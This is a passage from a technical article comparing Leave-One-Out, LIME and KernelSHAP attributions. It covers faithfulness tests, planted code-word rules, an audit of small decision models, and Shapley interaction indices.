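| Masks used in the test | Leave-One-Out | LIME, width 0.25 | KernelSHAP |
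|---|---|---|---|
| Each removes one group | 0 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| All seven possible removals | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Only the removal of everything | 0.490 | 0.286 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the test removes one group at a time, Leave-One-Out has the lowest possible infidelity. If it always removes everything, every attribution that sums to the full rise in the score has zero infidelity, however it divides the credit. If it draws masks according to the Shapley kernel, the Shapley values are optimal.

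*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem along the same lines. It treats eight attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, as ways to approximate a model in some neighbourhood of the input, and shows that no method can be best in all neighbourhoods.

### Testing the surrogate on new masks

For LIME and KernelSHAP, we can also check the fitted formula g directly:

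R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(v(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(v(z) − v̄)²

Here v̄ is the weighted average score. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, 0 means g does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse. If all eight masks in the example have equal weight, R² is 0.35 for KernelSHAP's formula, 0.13 for LIME's and −0.30 for Leave-One-Out's. The best additive formula reaches 0.68.

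This test should use masks that the fit did not use. With 60 words and 61 masks, a linear formula can usually reproduce any scores perfectly, even random numbers. With 512 masks, an unpenalised fit to random numbers still has an average R² of about 0.12.

A low R² does not always mean a useless ranking. Delaunay found a median R² of 0.028 for the yes/no question, measured on the masks used for the fit. He also tested the rankings on that question for one small model. Removing the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the probability by an average of 0.563, compared with 0.156 for removing words in random order. KernelSHAP on log-odds had a higher R² for its own target but a lower comprehensiveness, 0.497.

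For example, suppose a model's score is 1 if eight particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. If all masks are weighted equally, the best additive formula has an R² of only 8/255, or about 3%, because almost every masked input scores 0. Yet it gives each of the eight words the same positive attribution and every other word zero. This ranking is perfect, but adding up the attributions would predict the score of a masked input very badly. A low R² is therefore a reason not to rely on the sizes of the attributions, and their ranking has to be tested separately.

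### Planting a rule in advance

Delaunay also created cases in which he knew the right answer. He took routine clinical notes, inserted code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt", and told the model to classify any note containing them as immediate. If there are g code words, the test is

precision = (number of code words among the top g) / g

If the code words are "velvet" and "cobalt" and the two top-ranked words are "velvet" and "sunburn", precision is 0.5.

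The test makes sense only if the model follows the rule. Models with at least 3 billion parameters did so in 84% to 96% of cases, but the smallest almost never did, so Delaunay explained only cases in which the model had followed the rule. Models can also follow a slightly different rule from the planted one. Most of their answers were wrong when a note contained a longer word that includes the code word, such as "velvetwood". In such a case, an attribution that credits "velvetwood" describes the model correctly even though it doesn't match the instruction.

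Planted rules come closest to providing known correct attributions, but they are artificial. An attribution method's success on a rule about one code word is weak evidence that it will work on a model that weighs dozens of weak cues.

### Choosing a measure

Several of these tests favour a method by construction, because the method minimises the same error that the test measures.

| Measure | What it tests | Method it favours |
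|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | Whether the model needs the top group when all others are present | Leave-One-Out |
| Comprehensiveness with larger k, deletion area | Whether the model needs the top groups jointly | None |
| Sufficiency, insertion area | Whether the top groups are enough | None |
| Faithfulness estimate or infidelity, one group at a time | Whether the sizes match single removals | Leave-One-Out |
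| Infidelity with Shapley weights | Whether the sizes match removals of mostly small and large sets | KernelSHAP |
| R² with LIME's weights | Whether the formula fits near the input | LIME without a penalty |
| Sum of attributions | Whether they add up to the rise in the score | KernelSHAP |
| Planted rules | Whether the top groups include the known cues | Depends on the rule |

For every model and every sample of masks, KernelSHAP guarantees only that its attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the unmasked and fully masked inputs, because the regression enforces this sum. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with this property pass the sum test trivially.

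Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each favor opposite explanations of the same prediction. They argue that this disagreement is more than measurement error, because "accurately represents the model" leaves open what the explanation claims, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Those choices have to come from the setting, which may not settle all of them. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the "principal reasons" for the decision.

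This seems right, and it gives a practical way to choose a measure. Someone worried about a single failed sensor should test single removals, while someone who wants to shorten a prompt to its five most important sentences should measure sufficiency at k = 5. Reporting whichever measure gives the highest score defeats the purpose of testing the attribution for its intended use.

### Tests that share the attribution's masking

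When an attribution method and the test of its faithfulness both delete words, any odd model behavior caused by deletion affects both. Suppose a model's output becomes erratic whenever a sentence loses its verb. Leave-One-Out will attribute the output to the verb, and a deletion test will confirm that the verb matters.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that how deletion and insertion tests rank attribution methods depends strongly on the reference value that replaces removed inputs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore evaluates with two kinds of replacement. It also optimises its rankings of inputs for the area under the deletion and insertion curves. A good area is then weak evidence of anything beyond successful optimisation, unless it holds up with a different replacement.

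Removing less of the input distorts it less, so Gevaert and colleagues delete at most 15% of an image's pixels. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after each removal, so that it is trained on inputs with the same parts missing. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model can switch to other features. If we retrained the triage model without the chest pain, it would learn to rely on the blood pressure, and the test would show what the data contain instead of what the original model used.

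Across eight image datasets, Gevaert and colleagues found that different measures seem to capture different properties, and that a method's results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. They recommend rerunning the tests for each use.

### A fidelity score that did not move

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the k top-ranked features with their averages and computed

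F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

For XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, SHAP's average F was 0.620 whether Ralinirina and colleagues removed 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features. LIME's stayed between 0.620 and 0.622. They blame the model's overconfidence and conclude that F was no longer useful for telling good explanations from bad ones.

An F of 0.62 means that the output moved by 38% of its original value on average. Removing 82 of 83 features leaves almost nothing under any ranking, so 0.62 is roughly the value for an empty input. Reaching it after three features could mean that the ranking worked well and put everything the model used at the top, or that removing any three features would have had the same effect. Removing three random features would distinguish the two explanations, but the audit compares only SHAP and LIME.

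The paper also interprets its scale backwards. The formula gives an F of 1 when removing the top features changes nothing, but the paper describes an F near 1 as a sign that removing them noticeably shifts the prediction. For a neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6%, for an F of 0.984, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. The paper takes LIME's 0.984 as evidence that its top three features are important. The overall Trust Score averages F with a measure of stability, so rankings whose top features barely affect the model score higher.

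### Plausible and faithful attributions

Faithfulness is also different from agreement with human judgement. One of Delaunay's notes describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech who arrived by ambulance. The model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care, and KernelSHAP ranked "ambulance" second, above "droop". If the model's output does depend on the word "ambulance", the attribution is faithful and has found a weakness in the model. A doctor might still mark the ranking as a mistake, since arriving by ambulance is not a symptom of a stroke, so scoring attributions against the doctor's highlights could penalise a faithful one.

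The opposite error is harder to notice, because an attribution that highlights only "droop" and "slurred" looks convincing even if the model relied on something else. Comparing an attribution with the words a doctor highlights can show whether the model and the doctor agree, but only after another test has confirmed that the attribution reflects what the model relied on.

### Directed Prediction Change

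Infidelity is usually computed from random changes to the input, so it needs many model calls and varies slightly between runs. Deletion curves avoid this randomness but can be misleading for attributions that describe slopes. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.01 per heartbeat, a patient's heart rate is 60, and the reference value is 75. A gradient correctly gives heart rate a positive number, because a higher rate raises the score. Replacing 60 with 75 then raises the score by 0.15. A deletion test counts a positive attribution as wrong if removing the feature raises the score, so the gradient fails the test even though it is correct.

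Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct for the direction of the replacement:

DPC = sign(attribution) × sign(change in the feature) × (new score − old score)

In the example, all three factors are positive, so the gradient gets credit for 0.15. The test replaces features in ranked order, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measures the weighted area between the two resulting curves.

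On skin-lesion images, this took 40 model evaluations per explanation, compared with 640 for infidelity. The average running time fell from 4,925 to 594 seconds, which is 8.3 times faster (9.9 by the median). Repeating the test gives the same result because it involves no sampling. For linear models, where the gradient is known to be a correct explanation, the gradient scored barely better than random numbers on the ordinary deletion test but well above the other methods on DPC.

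The evidence that DPC measures the same thing as infidelity is mixed. Low infidelity and high DPC both indicate a faithful attribution, so the two should be negatively correlated. Across four models, the correlations ranged from −0.42 to −0.71 without LIME. Among LIME's many settings, they were −0.83, −0.64, −0.07 and +0.70. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the last two to outliers and to infidelity's narrow range of values. They also found DPC less accurate on images, where each step changes many pixels in different directions.

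A deterministic test can still be wrong in the same way every time, and DPC still depends on a reference value. DPC is most useful for table columns and pixels when the attribution describes a slope. Leave-One-Out and KernelSHAP compare the input with a reference value, so the ordinary deletion test suits them better.

### Guardrails for deletion tests

A steep deletion curve looks like success, but unnatural inputs can also make a model's performance collapse. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, propose three comparisons to detect this in tests that track a model's performance over a whole table of data:

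- They train a second model on shuffled labels, so that it can learn nothing useful. If the real model falls below this one's performance during the test, the replacements are probably misleading it.
- They add four columns of random numbers before training. Features that rank below the best of these columns are probably unimportant, and so are the changes from removing them.
- They remove features in random order. A useful ranking should make performance fall faster than this.

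They tried these guardrails on five datasets with three kinds of replacement. Replacing each value with the most distant possible value produced very steep curves, which on some datasets soon fell below the shuffled-label model. By their measure, these violations were about three times as large as those with medians or values from other rows.

They also recommend grouping the yes/no columns for one category, such as region, in the test, because replacing them separately can create a person who lives in two regions or in none.

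The first two guardrails require training new models, so people who can only query a model are limited to the random order, which also takes the least compute of the three.

### Checks to run before relying on an attribution

1. Check the sum. Compare the total of the attributions with v(all groups) − v(no groups). For KernelSHAP, any gap beyond rounding points to a bug, such as comparing log-odds attributions with probabilities. For Leave-One-Out and LIME, a large gap means that the numbers are not shares of the score.

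2. Compare the ranking with random ones. Compute the deletion area for the attribution's order and for about 20 random orders, which takes roughly 600 model calls with 30 groups. The attribution fails if its area falls inside the random range. In the example, the average over all six orders is 0.52, so the order C, A, B, at 0.57, does worse than chance.

3. Repeat the run with another seed. This applies to LIME and sampled KernelSHAP, and to any method if the model's own answers vary. A failure is a new top group or a changed sign on a group that the explanation mentions. More masks may fix it, unless the groups are tied.

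4. Change the reference value. Recompute the attribution with a second reasonable replacement, and also test the original ranking with it. If the top groups change, the explanation holds only for the first reference value. If random removals now cause almost as large a drop as the top-ranked ones, the model is probably reacting to the replacement itself.

5. Test the formula on held-out masks. Score a few hundred new masks from the same sampler and calculate R² on them. A value near zero or below means that the attributions cannot predict what happens when several groups disappear together. If the ranking passed the second check, it may still be worth reporting, but without the sizes.

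## What direct comparisons of the three methods found

Studies that compare explanation methods often give each method different feature groups or reference values, so their results may differ because of the masking rather than the methods. Delaunay's November 2026 audit of decision models uses the same feature groups and reference values for Leave-One-Out, LIME and KernelSHAP. This makes it an unusually fair comparison of the three on text, although many of its detailed scores come from one small model.

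### How the audit worked

Delaunay explained the answers to 100 inputs. Sixty were pairs of sentences from e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had highlighted the words that justified each answer. The other 40 inputs were triage notes, which a program had assembled from clinical findings, neutral filler and sometimes an alarming phrase with no diagnostic value. Delaunay therefore knew which words described the patient's condition.

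The audit covered six decision models with 0.4 to 9 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model limited to one-token answers. Each model answered a three-option question and a yes-or-no question about each input. All three methods deleted whole words and used the probability of the model's original answer as the score. LIME and KernelSHAP used 512 masks.

Since every method explained the same inputs, Delaunay could use paired tests, which compare two methods input by input. With these tests, a few inputs that are easy for every method don't hide a consistent difference between methods. He also used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

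### Faithfulness on ordinary text

The table shows the scores for Tev1-0.8B, a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters. High comprehensiveness and a low deletion area are good.

| Task and measure | Leave-One-Out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options: comprehensiveness | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| Sentence pairs, three options: deletion area | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.510 |
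| Sentence pairs, yes/no: comprehensiveness | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.156 |
| Sentence pairs, yes/no: deletion area | 0.511 | 0.399 | 0.359 | 0.666 |
| Triage, three options: comprehensiveness | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
| Triage, three options: deletion area | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.561 |
| Triage, yes/no: comprehensiveness | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.052 |
| Triage, yes/no: deletion area | 0.328 | 0.194 | 0.211 | 0.643 |

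All three methods are far better than random order, and Leave-One-Out is the weakest of them in every row. Averaged over all the explanations, comprehensiveness is 0.480 for Leave-One-Out, 0.553 for LIME, 0.541 for KernelSHAP and 0.127 for random order. Leave-One-Out achieves 83% of LIME's advantage over random order with far fewer model calls, 45 instead of 512 for a note of 44 words.

Leave-One-Out does worse on the deletion area than on comprehensiveness, with only about two thirds of KernelSHAP's advantage over random order. This is probably because comprehensiveness gives a lot of weight to removing just the top word, where no ranking can beat Leave-One-Out, whereas the deletion area counts every step until the text is empty.

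The same difference may explain why LIME has slightly higher comprehensiveness than KernelSHAP on all four tasks, while KernelSHAP has the better deletion area on three. LIME's kernel gives more weight to masks that keep most of the text, and measuring comprehensiveness never involves removing more than about half of it. KernelSHAP gives as much weight to nearly empty texts as to nearly complete ones, and nearly empty texts make up the end of a deletion curve.

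In the paired tests, KernelSHAP was clearly more faithful than Leave-One-Out on both measures, but it did not differ significantly from LIME in deletion area.

Delaunay also writes that LIME and KernelSHAP consistently beat Leave-One-Out on sufficiency, which measures how much of the probability is lost when only the top words remain. His scores for the sentence pairs contradict this. On the three-option question, the loss was 0.260 for KernelSHAP, 0.277 for Leave-One-Out and 0.289 for LIME, and the order was the same on the yes/no question. Leave-One-Out also had the best insertion area on both questions, at 0.790 and 0.854. On the triage notes, Leave-One-Out was last on both measures.

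One possible reason is that Leave-One-Out ranks redundant words low. A ranking with few duplicates near the top can rebuild a short sentence quickly, as the order A, C, B does in the three-group example, even if it performs worse when the test removes words.

### Probabilities or log-odds

Running KernelSHAP on log-odds instead of probabilities gave no consistent improvement on this text. For all six decision models, fitting to probabilities gave higher comprehensiveness, by 0.001 to 0.014. When Delaunay measured the drop in log-odds instead, fitting to log-odds scored about 1% higher for all six. Neither difference was significant. For Qwen3.5-4B, fitting to probabilities scored higher on both scales.

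The results for Tev1-0.8B varied more by task. Switching to log-odds raised comprehensiveness from 0.422 to 0.445 on the yes/no triage question but lowered it on the yes/no question about sentence pairs. Delaunay attributes the drop to the extreme log-odds of empty texts.

KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness also varied between models, from 0.483 for Clef-Flash-9B to 0.602 for Nimble-9B. A model whose probability falls sharply after any small deletion will score high under almost any ranking, so the higher score does not mean that KernelSHAP explains Nimble-9B better. The measure is useful for comparing methods on one model, but much less useful for comparing models.

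### A note about a stroke

The note about the man with facial droop and slurred speech shows how differently the methods handle a very confident answer, here a probability of 0.987 from Tev1-4B. The note also mentions that he wears glasses, has seasonal allergies and arrived by ambulance at a relative's insistence. These are the top five words from each method:

| Rank | Leave-One-Out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
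|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minutes (0.008) | droop (0.061) | slurred (0.154) | droop (1.091) |
| 2 | droop (0.007) | slurred (0.052) | ambulance (0.146) | slurred (1.071) |
| 3 | glasses (0.005) | sudden (0.032) | sudden (0.128) | sudden (1.013) |
| 4 | arrived (0.005) | speech (0.031) | emergency (0.124) | ambulance (0.888) |
| 5 | insistence (0.004) | ambulance (0.030) | droop (0.105) | emergency (0.834) |

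Leave-One-Out gives no word a score above 0.008. These scores are correct, since the probability stays at 0.979 or higher whichever word is removed. But the changes are so small that the ranking depends on minor quirks of the model, and "glasses" ranks above "slurred". Using log-odds would turn the 0.008 for "minutes" into about 0.5 but would not change the ranking, because if removing a word lowers the probability more, it also lowers the log-odds more.

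The top five words have a combined attribution of 0.029 with Leave-One-Out, 0.206 with LIME and 0.657 with KernelSHAP. In the three-group example, the attribution of each alarming finding also rises, from 0 with Leave-One-Out to 0.076 with LIME and 0.35 with KernelSHAP. The stroke symptoms are redundant evidence, so the probability falls a lot only when several of them are missing, and KernelSHAP gives the most weight to masks that remove nearly everything.

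In this case, LIME and KernelSHAP on log-odds rank the three main stroke cues first. Delaunay says this of the methods based on many masks in general, but his list for ordinary KernelSHAP puts "ambulance" second and "droop" fifth, behind "emergency", which comes from the phrase "emergency department".

KernelSHAP's heavy use of nearly empty notes could also explain this. If a note contains only a few words, "ambulance" or "emergency" may be enough to make the model answer yes. In the full note, the same words may add little to the evidence from the symptoms. A doctor asking why this patient got a high score would probably find LIME's list more useful, while an auditor looking for words that can trigger the model on weak evidence would learn more from KernelSHAP's.

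### Finding planted code words

Delaunay's planted rules allow a comparison against known answers. For each of the six decision models and each kind of rule, he used the methods to explain the first six cases in which the model had followed the rule. The methods masked words in the note but left the rule in place. The table gives each method's precision in finding the code words.

| Rule | Leave-One-Out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
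|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.085 |
| One code word, different capitals in the note | 0.965 | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| Two code words, both required | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.241 |
| Two code words, either sufficient | 0.640 | 0.744 | 0.982 | 0.073 |
| Three code words, any sufficient | 0.663 | 0.494 | 0.968 | 0.325 |
| One code word and a lookalike | 0.762 | 0.917 | 0.869 | 0.012 |

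The three methods perform nearly equally when the rule has a single code word or requires both words. Even Leave-One-Out can find both required words, because removing either one switches the rule off. When any one of two or three code words is enough to trigger the rule, KernelSHAP still ranks almost all of them at the top, while Leave-One-Out and LIME miss many. The differences between KernelSHAP and the other two methods were statistically significant.

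This is the A-or-B problem on real models. Tev1-4B gave a probability above 0.95 in 94% of the cases with redundant code words, so removing one of them hardly changed its output. Adding a third code word barely changes Leave-One-Out's score, because two are already enough to keep the output nearly the same when one is removed.

LIME gets worse when there are three redundant cues. A fit that weights all masked samples equally gives each cue only a quarter of the rise in the score, while KernelSHAP gives each a third. LIME's proximity kernel reduces each cue's share below a quarter. Smaller attributions are harder to distinguish from the random errors on the other words.

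The explanations' other scores follow the same order. With three redundant code words, removing the top-ranked words lowered the probability by an average of 0.591 for KernelSHAP, 0.408 for Leave-One-Out and 0.319 for LIME. Switching KernelSHAP to log-odds changed almost nothing, and it still scored 0.968 with three code words and 0.988 with two.

In the last row of the table, the note contains a decoy that resembles the code word, such as "satin" next to "velvet". Leave-One-Out may do worse here because some models partly react to the decoy too, which would make the real code word redundant. KernelSHAP on log-odds scored highest, at 0.929, but its lead over ordinary KernelSHAP was not significant.

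The row for three redundant words rests on 83 explanations of only 12 different notes. Random order scored 0.325 there, above the score of about 0.2 expected from picking three words at random from a typical 15-word note. LIME's 0.494 is therefore a rough figure, but the gap between it and KernelSHAP's 0.968 is too large to be chance. The rules are also much more clear-cut than anything a model learns from ordinary text, so the results may exaggerate how much the choice of method matters.

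### Agreement with people

Leave-One-Out came last on faithfulness but first on plausibility. For the triage notes, the next table shows the share of top-ranked words that fell inside the sentences describing clinical findings. For the sentence pairs, it shows the share that at least two annotators had highlighted. The scores are for Tev1-0.8B and include only correct answers.

| Method | Triage, three options | Triage, yes/no | Sentence pairs, three options | Sentence pairs, yes/no |
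|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-One-Out | 0.551 | 0.561 | 0.591 | 0.583 |
| LIME | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Random order | 0.325 | 0.335 | 0.216 | 0.221 |

Delaunay's explanation is that removing a single isolated keyword causes a sharp drop, so Leave-One-Out ranks such words highly. Annotators may think similarly, highlighting the words whose removal would change the answer. The gaps are modest, at no more than 0.08, but they are in the same direction in all four columns. The method that agreed most with human highlights also had the worst comprehensiveness and deletion area.

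KernelSHAP's tendency to rank words like "ambulance" too highly also shows up in the averages. In notes with an alarming but irrelevant phrase, 19% of its top words for the yes/no question came from that phrase, compared with 12% for Leave-One-Out and 25% for random order. When the question had three options, however, Leave-One-Out had the highest share of the three methods, at 16%.

The audit also compared masking with self-explanation. When Qwen3.5-4B listed the words behind its own triage answers, 45% of them fell inside the clinical sentences. Attributions computed by masking the same model's input reached 57%. This suggests that masking can produce explanations at least as sensible to a reader as the model's own, though it doesn't show which are more faithful.

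### Predicting scores for random masks

A benchmark from the year before, in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the audit. The paper introduced a method that also scores combinations of features, and compared it with LIME, KernelSHAP and the Banzhaf value (estimated with an equal-weight fit), but not with Leave-One-Out. Each method used between 16,000 and 43,000 masks per input, and the benchmark measured how well the resulting formula predicted the model's score on 10,000 new random masks.

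The inputs were film reviews for a sentiment classifier, and reading questions from DROP and HotpotQA for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. DROP requires counting and arithmetic. The table gives the average R² for some of the input lengths.

| Input | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
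| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

LIME and the Banzhaf value were the best of the additive methods at every input length. SHAP's R² was usually below 0, which is worse than predicting the average score every time. Kang and colleagues report that SHAP worsens as inputs grow. This is clear for the reviews, but on the other two datasets its scores rise and fall with no steady trend. They find SHAP's poor performance unsurprising because its attributions only have to sum to the right total.

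An invented model shows how much that requirement can cost. Suppose a text has M equally important words, and the score depends only on the share s of words that the mask keeps:

v = 1 − (1 − s)²

The score rises from 0 for the empty text to 1 for the full text, quickly at first and then more slowly. By symmetry, KernelSHAP gives each of the M words an attribution of 1/M. Its formula has to match the scores of the empty and full texts exactly, so it predicts a score equal to s, the fraction of words kept. When half of the words are kept, the formula predicts 0.5, but the actual score is 0.75.

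Most random masks keep about half of the words, so the formula is wrong by about 0.25 on nearly all of them. This error stays the same size in longer texts, but the scores the formula has to predict vary less, because random masks rarely remove much more or less than half of a long text's words. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.16 with 10 words and 0.05 with 100. R² measures the error relative to that spread, so it falls from about −1 with 10 words to −23 with 100.

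An equal-weight fit to the same model also gives each word exactly 1/M, but its R² is 0.96 with 10 words and above 0.99 with 100. The two methods differ only in the constant φ₀, which the equal-weight fit can raise from 0 to almost 0.25. In this benchmark, the equal-weight fit would look excellent and the other method useless, even though their explanations would be identical.

Real models are more complicated, and the attributions may also differ, but much of SHAP's poor result could come from the constant, which nobody reads as part of an explanation. The result does matter to anyone using the formula to approximate the model on heavily masked inputs. LIME or an equal-weight fit is better for that.

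Delaunay removes words in ranked order and ignores the sizes of the attributions, while Kang and colleagues remove words at random and test the whole formula, including its constant. KernelSHAP can therefore do well on the first test and fail the second for the same model and input.

### Comparisons on tables

Pereira and colleagues compared the methods on 32 tabular datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. They call Leave-One-Out "feature ablation". For each dataset, they explained up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three misclassified.

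Pereira and colleagues' first measure, the faithfulness estimate, correlates the attributions with the changes in the prediction. For correctly classified rows, the average correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for Leave-One-Out, from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, depending on the models' accuracy. They acknowledge that the measure favours Leave-One-Out because both perturb features in much the same way.

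LIME's low scores probably also come from a mismatch between how it was run and how it was scored. In this study, LIME added small random changes to the row instead of masking features, and it gave most weight to samples very close to the original, so its coefficients describe slopes. The measure replaces values with a baseline, so it can give a correct slope a low score, as ordinary deletion tests can with gradients.

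A second measure, selectivity, removes features in ranked order and is similar to the deletion area. It showed almost no difference between the methods. In the group with the most accurate models, for example, correctly classified rows averaged 0.280 for Leave-One-Out, 0.291 for KernelSHAP and 0.299 for LIME, where lower is better. Leave-One-Out had the best average in nine of the ten accuracy groups, though usually by a very small margin.

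Leave-One-Out did better here than in Delaunay's audit, where it clearly lost on the same kind of test. Part of the reason may be that Pereira and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP only 200 samples each, while the datasets had 93 columns on average and up to 1,776. When there are more columns than samples, KernelSHAP's regression has no unique solution. Leave-One-Out tests every column once and has no sampling error, so its only drawback on wide tables is the time for the extra calls.

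Pereira and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each method spreads credit. For rows that even the most accurate models had got wrong, the average entropy was 2.57 for Leave-One-Out, 4.97 for LIME and 5.22 for KernelSHAP, equivalent to dividing credit evenly among 13, 144 and 185 features respectively. Leave-One-Out gives exactly zero to any feature whose removal doesn't change the prediction, but LIME and KernelSHAP give small random attributions to many features when they are fitted with too few masks.

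LIME performed best in a test that changed the inputs slightly and measured how much the attributions changed. On correctly classified rows, its average change was between 0.12 and 0.45, compared with 0.99 to 1.40 for KernelSHAP and 0.07 to 0.64 for Leave-One-Out. If KernelSHAP drew new masks for every altered row, part of its instability is sampling variation, which more masks would reduce. Leave-One-Out's attributions were often steady but occasionally changed enormously, with one maximum of 72.6. Tree models can cause such jumps, because a tiny change may push an input value across a threshold.

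### A model with known effects

*Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) reports an older comparison, which used a logistic regression trained to predict from admission notes whether a patient would die in hospital. For a given note, each term adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the correct attributions are known.

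For one patient, SHAP's list of top features matched the true list except that it included "coumadin", a blood thinner, instead of the placeholder for numbers. LIME's list shared only two features with the true one, "intubated" and the stem of "unresponsive". Naylor and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a second interpretable model.

LIME's failure is odd, because an unpenalised fit recovers an additive model exactly, given enough varied masks, and Ribeiro and colleagues had found more than 90% of the relevant words with LIME on similarly simple models. Interactions between words cannot be the reason if the score is the log-odds. The cause was more likely how the program generated its samples or which output scale it explained. Burger's census experiment showed that LIME's sampler alone can strongly affect which feature ranks first. The result also comes from a single patient, which is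 very little evidence about LIME in general.

### Images and generated text

LIME and KernelSHAP performed almost equally well when they used the same feature groups, both in Delaunay's audit and in Pihlgren and Främling's test on photographs. In the audit, their average comprehensiveness differed by only 0.012. The results with planted rules show that the two methods can differ more when several cues are redundant.

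For generated text, ContextCite's equal-weight fit matched or beat Leave-One-Out when Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed several top-ranked sentences at once. This is consistent with Delaunay's results for words.

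## Redundant and combined features that one score per feature cannot show

KernelSHAP found the planted code words about equally well whether the rule required both words or either one was enough. Its scores therefore identified the right words but could not show which rule the model was following.

### Two rules with the same attributions

The same thing happens in the three-group example, where A is the chest pain and B is the low blood pressure. The table compares the two versions of the invented model on notes without C.

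| | Either finding is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score with A alone | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Score with B alone | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Score with A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| KernelSHAP attribution for A, and for B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Pairwise difference | −0.7 | +0.7 |

KernelSHAP's attributions don't distinguish the two rules. Leave-One-Out's scores do differ, at 0 and 0.7, but a word that the model ignores also gets 0, and a finding that adds 0.7 on its own also gets 0.7.

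The last row of the table separates the rules. It compares the effect of adding both findings with the sum of their separate effects, which simplifies to

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

For the first rule this is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, because the two findings together add 0.7 less than the sum of their separate effects. For the second it is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.7. If A and B acted independently, it would be zero, as it is for A and C.

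### The Shapley interaction index

The pairwise difference can depend on which other groups are present. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, therefore averages it over all the masks that remove both groups. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [s! (M − s − 2)! / (M − 1)!] × (v(z with i and j) − v(z with i) − v(z with j) + v(z))

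Here s is the number of groups that z keeps. As with the Shapley value, every mask size gets the same total weight. With three groups, the average covers two masks, the empty one and C alone, each with weight 1/2. The difference for A and B is the same in both, so the index is −0.7 for the first rule and +0.7 for the second.

When three groups interact, the difference for two of them can depend on whether the third is present, and the index averages over both cases. Suppose any one of the three groups is enough to raise a score from 0 to 1. The difference for the first two is −1 when the third is absent and 0 when it is present, so the index is −0.5. If the score rises only when all three are present, the difference is 0 when the third is absent and 1 when it is present, so the index is +0.5.

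Whether two words look redundant or complementary also depends on the output scale. Suppose each word adds 2 to a model's log-odds, whatever else is in the text, so the words don't interact on the log-odds scale. In a text where the log-odds start at 0, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one word and 0.98 with both. The pairwise difference is −0.28, so the words look redundant on the probability scale. In a text where the log-odds start at −4, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with one word and 0.50 with both. The difference is +0.28, so they look complementary.

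### What a negative value leaves open

A negative interaction index can mean either that two features are redundant or that one switches the other off, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out. People often assume redundancy, and they read a positive index as a sign that the features work together.

Suppose chest pain adds 0.7 to the triage score unless the note also contains "ruled out yesterday". The score is 0.1 with neither phrase, 0.8 with chest pain alone, 0.1 with "ruled out yesterday" alone and 0.1 with both. The pairwise difference is again −0.7, even though the two phrases are not substitutes.

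The four scores behind the difference show whether the features are redundant, so they are worth reporting with it. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter definition of redundancy along these lines, in which each feature alone should nearly suffice and both together should score about the same as the stronger one alone. Chest pain and low blood pressure meet this definition, but "ruled out yesterday" does not.

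### Recovering planted rules from five words

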